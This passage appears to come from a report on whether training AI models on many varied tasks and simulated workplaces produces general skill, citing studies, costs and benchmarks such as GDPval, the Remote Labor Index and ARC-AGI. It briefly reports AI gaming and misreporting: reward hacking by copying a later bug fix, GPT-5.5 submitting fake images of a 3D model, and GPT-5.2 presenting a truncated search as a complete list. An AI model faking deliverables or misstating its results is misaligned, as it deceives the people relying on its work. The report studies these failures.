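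The agent had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones. After training, DeepMind fixed its weights and gave it unseen tasks. It explored on the first attempts, used what it found on later ones, and improved within minutes, at roughly the pace of human players. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on many tasks can produce an agent that learns new ones efficiently, because the agent had to discover a rule by experiment and then exploit it. But the physics, controls and types of rule were the same as in training.

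Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of simulated agents on recordings of earlier play in four environments, including a robot warehouse and a battle game. Within each environment, tasks differed in features such as the layout and the number of agents. Models trained on 5 to 10 tasks scored on average 3.2 times as high on held-out tasks as models trained on one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 in a foraging game to 5.4 in the warehouse. When the researchers instead added more recordings of the same warehouse tasks, scores rose on those tasks but leveled off on new ones.

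These agents had no practice attempts on the test tasks, so the experiment measured how well their existing skill carried over, whereas the Adaptive Agent experiment measured how quickly agents could improve.

Hidaoui and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a trained system can do on a new task:

shortfall ≤ ε + 2Ld

The shortfall is the difference between the best possible score and the system's score. On the right, ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L is the most that any strategy's score can change per unit of distance. The proof takes three steps:

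1. When the system moves from the nearest training task to the new one, its score falls by at most Ld.
2. On the training task itself, the system is at most ε below the best possible score.
3. The best strategy for the new task can score at most Ld more there than it would on the training task.

If scores run from 0 to 100, ε is 5 and L is 20, then the shortfall is at most 25 points when the distance d to the nearest training task is 0.5. When d is 2, the limit rises to 85 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Further practice on the same tasks can reduce only ε, whereas adding well-chosen tasks reduces d.

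The bound is a worst case. It would hold even for a system that reused its behavior from the nearest training task, so it can't show that a system has learned to learn. It also requires scores to change smoothly from task to task, and Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail where the structure of tasks changes abruptly. They define the distance between tasks by how much the rewards and the consequences of actions differ. They could not compute this for their own experiments, so they used measurable features such as the number of agents instead. Such substitutes can mislead, because tasks that look similar may have different solutions. For example, the riddle about ten kilos of steel is worded almost the same as the one-kilo version but has a different answer.

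### Which tasks to add

Developers who can't include every task can choose the ones that teach the most. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They trained it on 16 of them, chosen so that each object appeared exactly once with each container and each button, and each container appeared exactly once with each button.

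One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3. For each pairing of an object with a container, the designer adds the two numbers, divides by 4 and uses the remainder to pick the button. With ten of each, the same method needs 100 of the 1,000 possible tasks.

After training on the 16 tasks, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. A robot trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, because each task received more demonstrations.

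Wang and colleagues also trained the robot on just four tasks that together included every object, container and button once. The robot learned those four, but its success rate on the other 60 was only 0.4%. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, that rate rose to 54.7%. This is evidence of quick retraining rather than success on unseen tasks, because the robot had by then seen a demonstration of every task. The same small amount of data was much less useful to a robot trained from scratch, which suggests that the first robot could already make the movements and lacked only the link between new instructions and the right movements.

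In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the correct place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Robots that had seen fewer combinations of first object and second container put both objects in the same container more often. Wang and colleagues note that longer tasks may require coverage of combinations of three or more choices, rather than just pairs.

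Adding variety can also have a cost. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters on records of actions in small artificial worlds. The model had to learn the rules that determine when an action is possible and what it changes. In these experiments, "more variety" could mean two things, and they had opposite effects:

| What the researchers increased | Range | Accuracy at picking an allowed action |
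|---|---|---|
| Different starting situations, with the same rules | 50 to 1,600 | 39.0% to 61.8% |
| Types of action, each with its own rules | 5 to 20 | 88.1% to 65.1% |

With the total amount of training held fixed, adding more types of action made the model worse even at types it had been able to learn. Its accuracy at predicting the results of five types fell from 98.7% to 47.7% on identical questions when it trained on 20 types instead of only those five. Each type received much less practice in the 20-type training. Developers who add tasks usually add training too, however, and a larger model might handle 20 types better.

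A larger training budget doesn't make up for poorly chosen data. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared varied pre-training data with data concentrated on a narrower range of patterns, keeping the total amount of training the same. They report that data resembling benchmark tests can improve scores on those tests, while broader data leads to better generalization. Much of their evidence comes from statistical properties of the networks' weights, which only indirectly measure what a model can do.

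### Longer tasks and misleading shortcuts

A new task can also differ from the training tasks in length. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models on short texts and tested them on texts between 2 and 64 times as long. They compared a model that read the whole text with the same model inside a harness, which is software that supplies a model's tools and memory. Their harness stored the text separately, and the model could write a program to split the text into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combine the answers.

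In one test, the model had to classify many short items in a long document and answer questions about the totals. Training on a mixture of short tasks raised the harness version's score from 0.32 to 0.60 on documents eight times as long, while the version that read the whole document directly stayed at 0.32. Zhang and colleagues explain that the whole document is unfamiliar in length, but each copy of the model in the harness receives a short piece of a kind it can already handle.

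The same training also helped with tasks from other subjects when a similar strategy could solve them. The harness version's score on a search through mathematics questions rose from 0.12 to 0.30, although none of its training tasks involved that search.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied why splitting up a task helps even when length alone is not an obstacle. They trained two small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One transformer's input included all the working so far, while the other's included only the part of the expression it was solving.

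Both were nearly perfect on new expressions whose working was no longer than in training. On longer ones, their results diverged sharply:

| Length of the working, relative to the longest in training | Sees only the current part | Sees all the working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

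Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time.

To find out what the failing model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data. In one version, a number from deep inside the working always equaled the final answer. The model that saw all the working scored 100% on new examples with the same coincidence. When the researchers removed the coincidence, its accuracy fell to 7%, and it gave the planted number in 92.7% of cases. The model that couldn't see that number still scored 87.3%.

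Yang and colleagues argue that training favors the simplest rule that fits the data. "Copy this number" is simpler than "evaluate the expression", and both rules gave the same answers in training. Their conclusion that "coverage can hurt" refers to coverage of possible rules, which grows as a model is shown more of the intermediate steps. Their experiment did not show that training on more tasks is harmful.

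It does show, though, that tasks can differ in thousands of ways and still share the one feature that misleads the model. Examples without the coincidence were needed to distinguish the two rules, and a million more expressions containing it would not have helped. A test drawn from the same source as the training tasks will not reveal the problem.

Varying the length of training examples can make a model more accurate across different lengths. Long and colleagues trained one model only on sequences of 16 actions and another on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16. Averaged over tests at different lengths, the model trained on the mixture predicted the final state correctly 99.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the other, even though the mixture contained about 30% less text. The model trained only on long sequences did particularly badly on short ones.

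### Transfer to unrelated tasks

Success at longer versions of a task is weak evidence of success at tasks that need a different approach. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested models trained on their six short tasks on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share the same solution structure. In the harness, a weaker model's average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3, while a stronger model's rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

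They then built practice tasks for each benchmark, with different content but the same kind of solution. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised the stronger model's average to 52.9, a gain almost three times as large. The task designers had access to separate examples from the same families as the benchmarks, so the gain was largely an improvement in coverage.

Perhaps six tasks were simply too few. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the weaker model on 17 families of existing tasks, which involved following instructions, remembering users' preferences and answering questions about several documents, among other things. They tested it on six benchmarks outside the mixture:

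| Training of the weaker model | Average on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.3 |
| Six short tasks | 27.1 |
| Practice tasks designed for the benchmarks | 31.0 |
| 17 families of tasks | 31.6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer from the broad mixture as weak, which seems harsh given that scores rose by more than 12 points and the mixture did as well as practice designed for the tests. But about half of the increase came from one benchmark, LongReason. On the other five, the average rose from 14.3 to 21.3. Some of the improvement also came from this model learning to submit an answer instead of continuing until it ran out of turns, and almost any training in the harness taught it that. They did not test the broad mixture on the stronger model, which started with fewer such faults and gained much less from the six short tasks.

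### New members of a family and new families

Variety worked best in experiments where one method could solve every task and the training tasks were varied enough to make that method more useful than memorized answers or a shortcut. For example, ridge regression solves every task that Raventós and colleagues could generate, and the Adaptive Agent could use the same cycle of exploring and exploiting in each of its worlds. Variety helped much less when new tasks needed a different method, when a fixed amount of practice had to be split among rules, or when all the training examples shared a misleading pattern.

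All of these studies tested their systems on something new, but what they kept the same matters just as much:

| Study | New in the test | Unchanged from training |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | The eight hidden numbers | A linear relationship with eight inputs |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled pixels, labels, some image collections | Learning to label images from examples |
| Adaptive Agent | Layouts, goals, hidden rules | The physics, controls and types of rule |
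| Hidaoui and colleagues | Layouts, numbers of agents | The game or simulated workplace |
| Wang and colleagues | Combinations of choices | Every object, container and button |
| Long and colleagues | Situations | The rules for each action |
| Yang and colleagues | Longer calculations | The functions in the expressions |
| Zhang and colleagues, broad mixture | The benchmarks, many with different solutions | Working through long texts in the same harness |

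Only the last of these experiments trained on many families of tasks and tested on different ones. The others mostly tested new tasks from families used in training, which can't distinguish a general learner from a specialist. For example, a program that can only do ridge regression and one that tries several kinds of equation and keeps the best fit could give nearly identical answers on any number of linear problems. Their answers would differ once the data followed a curve.

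The number of tasks in a training set can therefore overstate its breadth. The 32,768 regression tasks are a large sample of linear regressions, but they all belong to one family. To estimate how well a system handles unfamiliar families, researchers have to keep whole families out of training and test on those. Seventeen families are still a small sample, and frontier developers train much larger models on many more, so the controlled experiments can't settle how far those models' learning extends.

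The distinction also changes the arithmetic for the company whose next task has a 4% chance of being new. Suppose that 3 of those 4 percentage points are new members of familiar families, of which the system can handle 90%, and the remaining point is new families, of which it can handle 20%. Its failure rate from new tasks is then

3% × 0.1 + 1% × 0.8 = 1.1%

If the company tested only new members of familiar families and applied the 90% to everything, it would predict a failure rate of 0.4%. Nearly three quarters of the actual failures would come from the new families, which make up a quarter of the new tasks.

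## Office work: training models on the tasks of the economy

AI companies are making the largest deliberate attempt so far to widen their models' coverage of tasks. They build or buy simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practices professional tasks and a program scores the results. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel wrote that the companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skills.

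Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report rapid growth in training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and summarizing sales data in a spreadsheet. An environment is the software and data a model can act on. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, and one imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

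### Inside one environment

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe an environment that simulates an online seller of computer parts. They work for Surge AI, which sells environments and so benefits if this kind of training works. The model plays a customer support agent, and one round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a task. A customer might ask whether the parts in an order fit together and, if they don't, what to change and what the new total would be.
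2. The model looks up the order, the catalog and the compatibility rules, using some of the 23 tools available. The simulated company has more than 2,500 records, including warranties and support tickets.
3. The model attempts the same task 16 times. Each attempt takes place in a separate copy of the company, so a refund issued in one attempt doesn't affect the others.
4. A second language model grades each final answer against a checklist that experts wrote for the task. The score is the share of items that the answer satisfies.
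5. The training program compares each score with the average of the 16. It adjusts the weights to make the steps in better attempts more likely and the steps in worse attempts less likely.

Suppose the checklist has five items and the average score is 0.5. Training reinforces an attempt that satisfies four items (a score of 0.8) and discourages one that satisfies only one (0.2). If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model completes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the model passes it about 70% of the time.

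Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks and tested it on 150 others. Its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, counting a task as passed only if the answer satisfied every item on the checklist. The trained model still failed nearly two thirds of the test tasks, even though they came from the same simulated company as the training tasks and had the same tools and policies.

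Some of the failures reflect a lack of ordinary office know-how. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, using a search tool that returns at most ten results. It got ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. A clerk who had used the tool for a week would probably know to ask for the next page.

The training also improved GLM 4.6's results outside the simulated company:

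| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for a different retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most informative of these, because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. After training, the model solved 19 tasks in all three of its runs, up from 10. It also took about 33 turns per task instead of 28, so part of the improvement may come from a general habit of checking and continuing. It remained weak at monitoring systems and at using the note-taking program Notion, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that such skills may need their own environments. They trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a cheaper or less realistic environment,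 so the experiment can't show which of Corecraft's features produced the transfer.

### What the environments cost

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Older suppliers of human-labeled data, including Surge and Mercor, also sell environments, and AI developers build their own. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

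| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing to train on one task | $2,400 |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. The computing figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that a task is reused in five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. Mechanize builds environments, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that buyers should pay for better tasks.

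Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may copy the fix from a later version of the program. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to produce quick, buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. The founder of a company that builds training environments said finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work.

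### Which occupations a model could practice

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how much of the US economy this method could reach. They took 17,951 descriptions of tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and had a language model judge whether a developer could build an environment for each. Tasks that need a body, about 44% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as how reliably someone could check the result, how cheaply software could imitate the setting and how much the task varies. The index for a task is

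index = (average rating - 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An average rating of 7 gives an index of about 67. Data entry keyers scored highest of any occupation, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing occupations averaged 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and construction 8. Mid-level employees scored higher than beginners or executives.

The index differs from older measures of exposure to AI, which estimate how much time a language model can save a worker now. The older measures rate power plant operators and railroad conductors low because they work little with text, but their work has quick feedback and results that software can check. The older measures rate chief executives high, but their success is harder to define and their surroundings are harder to simulate. Across all occupations, the new index has a correlation of 0.91 with one well-known older measure. Much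 of that is because both treat physical work as something AI can't do, and the correlation falls to 0.38 for tasks that a computer could do.

Because the index averages eight ratings, a task that nobody can grade reliably can still rank high. If it got a 1 for checking and a 9 for everything else, its average would be 8 and its index 78, higher than that of data entry keyers, even though reinforcement learning can't work without a usable score. This may partly explain why mental health counselors come out slightly above the median, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite the results of psychotherapy as an example of something experts dispute. Two other language models gave very similar rankings, but all three could share the same mistakes, and nobody has yet compared the index with the jobs that companies actually automate.

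The market prices make it possible to estimate what a first layer of coverage would cost. Suppose a developer bought 1,000 tasks for each of the 894 occupations, as many as Mehta and colleagues used to train their model, and ignored the fact that many of these jobs are physical:

- 894,000 tasks at $1,000 each cost $0.9 billion.
- Computing at $2,400 per task costs $2.1 billion.
- One $300,000 environment per occupation costs $0.3 billion.

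The total is about $3.3 billion. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion in 2026 on computing for research and development, so a leading developer could afford this. But that money would buy only one simulated employer per occupation, and the Corecraft model was still failing most of its tasks after that much practice. The cost of thorough coverage depends on how many employers and unusual cases each occupation needs, which the index doesn't measure.

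### The case for thousands of environments

Covering the economy's tasks would be much cheaper if models trained on enough environments could learn the remaining tasks by themselves. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predict that this will happen. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

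Barnett and colleagues argue by analogy with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on general text and then retrained it for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, often better than the specialized models. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, where models are trained in a few narrow environments and do poorly elsewhere. They think training in thousands of varied environments would bring the same change.

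Barnett and colleagues estimate the necessary scale of training from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. If developers used as much computing for reinforcement learning as they then used for pre-training, a model would get about a thousand times more training, equivalent to 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000 years, about as much labor as some of the largest software projects have taken.

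Nobody can write that many tasks by hand, so one proposal is "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The internet has plenty of programs to copy, and the grader only has to compare the copy's behavior with the original's. This training would reward careful reading and recovery from mistakes on projects that would take a person months.

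Barnett and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to automate all labor. They expect the resulting models to complete complex software projects from precise specifications, but to lack people's open-ended abilities, including high-level management and planning outside software. The analogy with GPT-3 is also weaker than it first appears, because GPT-3 learned from text about nearly every subject, while ten thousand years of copying software is a very large sample from one family of tasks, like the 32,768 linear regressions.

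### Patel's dilemma

Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training is hard to reconcile with predictions that AGI is close. People learn on the job and don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn the same way, teaching them spreadsheets and web browsers in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't near. Patel took the developers' spending on this training as a sign that they expect their models to keep learning poorly at work.

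Patel agreed that, for common tools, teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. But Patel thought that people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one company. At a dinner, a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that nobody would build a training program for every such detail of every job.

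Both halves of the dilemma allow a middle position. Environments can make money before models get better at learning, and may help them get better. By June 2026, Patel was writing that this training had made agents competent enough to start doing real work and learn from the experience. A system that can't learn on the job might not count as AGI, but it could still do a large share of paid work.

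### When covering a rare task pays

Whether anyone would train a model to recognize one laboratory's macrophages depends partly on the cost. Suppose the training requires a $20,000 copy of the laboratory's software, 50 practice tasks at $1,000 each ($50,000), and computing at $2,400 per task ($120,000). The total would be $190,000.

A biologist takes half an hour to sort a batch of slides, which costs the laboratory $30. Running the model costs $5 per batch, and so does having someone check the result. When the model is wrong, the biologist has to do the batch anyway. The saving is therefore

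saving per batch = success rate × $30 - $5 - $5

With a success rate of 90%, the saving is $17 per batch, and the training pays for itself after about 11,200 batches. A laboratory that sorts ten batches a week sorts 520 a year.

| Situation | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, 90% success | 21 years |
| 1,000 laboratories with the same kind of slides, 90% success | 8 days |
| 1,000 laboratories, 37% success | 4 months |
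| One laboratory, 90% success, training ten times cheaper | 2 years |

Patel and the AI researcher could both be right about this task. Training would probably work, but nobody would pay for it for a single laboratory. It would be worth paying for if practice on one laboratory's slides were enough for the other 999, so transfer between similar tasks matters more here than the price of an environment. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also observe that a developer has to spread a fixed cost over enough uses, and add that low wages weaken the case for automating some of the easiest jobs to learn.

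The third row also shows how much the saving depends on reliability. At Corecraft's pass rate of 37%, the saving is only $1.10 per batch, because a person has to check everything and redo most of it.

### Filling the gaps one at a time

Some people answer pessimism like Patel's by treating the whole AI industry as the learner. Companies notice a valuable skill that their models lack, build environments that teach it, and include those in the next training run. Repeating this process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, and new jobs as they appear, even if each model still learned less efficiently than a person. Drexler's services worked in a similar way. The process would speed up if models needed less training for each additional skill, or if AI took over building environments, as in the last row of the table.

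Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same facts. His *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the recent improvement credited to better algorithms came from better data. He compares the effort to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge by hand, and thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow. Because so much preparation is needed, he came to expect AGI slightly later.

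Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which is paid to find experts who write tasks. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025), he predicts that such work will grow into a large industry. He gives an anecdote about a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent that was using a software tool. All of them found some easily at first, but six months later only 20 still could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could find mistakes again.

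Foody presents this as evidence that AI will continue to need human teachers. It also shows that filling the gaps worked within the original range of tasks, but the resulting skill did not extend reliably to longer ones. If that pattern held everywhere, a large part of the economy could consist of people who solve each new problem once and record the solution, which AI would then repeat almost for free. Foody gives the example of tax returns, where the one-time cost of teaching a model to file them would replace the yearly cost of filing.

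Recording existing jobs might not take long if everyone cooperated. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. But many companies treat such data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI firms attract business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects high prices and exclusive agreements to overcome most of this reluctance.

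Forethought mainly argues that developers won't need to cover every job, because they could first automate AI research, and the automated researchers could then design a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. In his December essay, Patel found a similar idea very implausible, because systems that lack a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that human researchers have worked on for the better part of a century. In response to a related doubt, Forethought argues that learning methods usually transfer well between fields even when trained networks don't. It also concedes that automating AI research may itself require environments for many parts of that work, in which case developers would still depend on coverage, but for one occupation instead of hundreds.

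### Work that can't be repeated in bulk

ARC Prize gives two conditions for automating a task with current methods: the underlying model must have relevant knowledge, and the task must provide verifiable feedback. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that the task must be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times from the same starting point.

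He uses this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating websites than at programming. Checking whether an online order went through is easy, but Amazon would detect and block 1,000 agents that tried the same purchase on its site, whereas a developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of a software project. Identical starting points also make it easier to learn from the results. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the cause must be what the agents did rather than a difference in their starting circumstances.

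Copies of websites solve this problem for online shopping, and Patel expects rapid progress when AI can build accurate copies by itself. He sees no similar solution for starting a business, winning court cases or running an election campaign. The results may take years and depend on how other people react, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. Because such experience is rare, Patel thinks this kind of work requires efficient learning.

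Even a purely intellectual task can involve a long wait for feedback. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Sanderson described how several mathematicians studied symmetry in equations over about a century before the field agreed on the value of this work. A grader at the time would have rejected some of the most important contributions, as the French academy did. Sanderson suspects that models can tell a mediocre student essay from an excellent one, but not an excellent student essay from something people would choose to read. If he is right, training with a model as the grader would stop helping at about the level where good professional writing begins.

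Developers hope that practice on repeatable tasks will carry over to other tasks. An agent that has learned to plan, test its ideas and recover from errors in thousands of simulations might do the same in a real company. Patel considers this an open empirical question. He cites one reason for doubt, a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

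### Results on professional work

Two tests that try to measure how well AI models do paid work give very different impressions. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that these judges rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the human's in about 71% of comparisons.

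The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay. They include architectural plans, animations, audio production and web applications, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept what the AI delivers. While GPT-5.2 was matching professionals in most GDPval comparisons, no system had completed even 5% of these projects acceptably. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported the results up to July 2026:

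| System | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at the launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If the model had failed all the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because its tokens cost more. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the harness had also improved. A second agent now inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections.

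Differences in design explain much of the gap between models' scores on the two tests. GDPval tasks usually come with clear instructions and require a document, spreadsheet or presentation, formats that models see constantly in training. The freelance projects involve 72 file types and often need specialized design software. One serious flaw can make a whole freelance project unacceptable, whereas a GDPval answer only has to compare well with a person's attempt. A model trained on a wide range of routine documents can therefore do very well on GDPval and badly on the freelance projects.

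The freelance projects are also hard to turn into training environments, because AI can't yet grade them. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with an automated one, which overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Training against a grader that accepted the images would teach AI models to fake more of them.

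Newer models have not closed the gap on demanding work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented its new models as "A new standard for professional work". The same month, in *GDPx*, Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) tested models on expert tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth its price. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for selecting work by its share of the economy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

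Low scores on these tests could reflect missing practice, slow learning or both. AI companies rarely disclose which tasks they train on, so outsiders also can't tell how much of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 16.1%, came from practice on similar projects and how much from a better ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

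## The ARC-AGI puzzles: tests built to be unlike the training data

Outsiders don't know what a model has practiced, so its scores on professional work can't show how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid this problem. Each task follows its own rule, ARC Prize keeps its scoring tasks secret, and the designers try to make them unlike anything a developer could have trained on. If the design works, training on more kinds of tasks shouldn't raise the scores.

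ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the ARC-AGI tests, has released three versions. AI systems took about five years to do well on version 1 but less than six months to reach a nearly perfect score on version 3, though people disagree about how they reached that score.

### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of version 1, which Chollet published in 2019. The test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, usually three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

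In the puzzle labeled 4cd1b7b2, each grid is four cells by four, and some cells are blank. The rule is to fill the blanks so that each of four colors appears once in every row and column. If we number the colors 1 to 4 and the top row is blank, 1, 2, 3, then the blank must be 4. If the next row is blank, 3, 1, blank, then it still needs a 2 and a 4. The first column already has a 4, so the 2 goes on the left and the 4 on the right.

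Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The same statement announced a breakthrough in December 2024 by OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-3 and GPT-4o had answered almost immediately, but o3, like OpenAI's slightly earlier o1, first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, so it could propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

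### How models absorbed the format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the colored grids but used rules with more steps. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. By December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had tested scored 37.6%, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers scored 54%.

ARC Prize (2025) suspected that some of this progress came from familiarity with the puzzles. The test files represent colors as numbers. ARC Prize's instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which color, but the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's own color codes. Its training data evidently included enough ARC-AGI material for it to recognize the format from the numbers alone.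 ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had included this material deliberately, or how much it had helped.

The scoring puzzles were still secret, so no model could simply have memorized the answers. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for version 3, describes how a developer could prepare a model anyway:

1. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones.
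2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks its solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. The developer repeats the process with the improved model, until it has practiced on millions of puzzles.

After that much practice, most of the secret puzzles would be similar to one the model had already solved. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" because the developer tries to guess every possible task in advance.

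ARC Prize calls this result "overfitting on knowledge." In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and then does badly on the test. Here the model does well on new puzzles, which is enough for a developer who only wants a puzzle solver, but it would do worse on other kinds of problems than its score suggests.

Based on the 2025 results, ARC Prize named two conditions for automating a task: the model has relevant knowledge, and the task provides verifiable feedback. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 provide that feedback because a model can check a proposed rule against the example pairs, and they met the knowledge condition once models had learned enough of their format.

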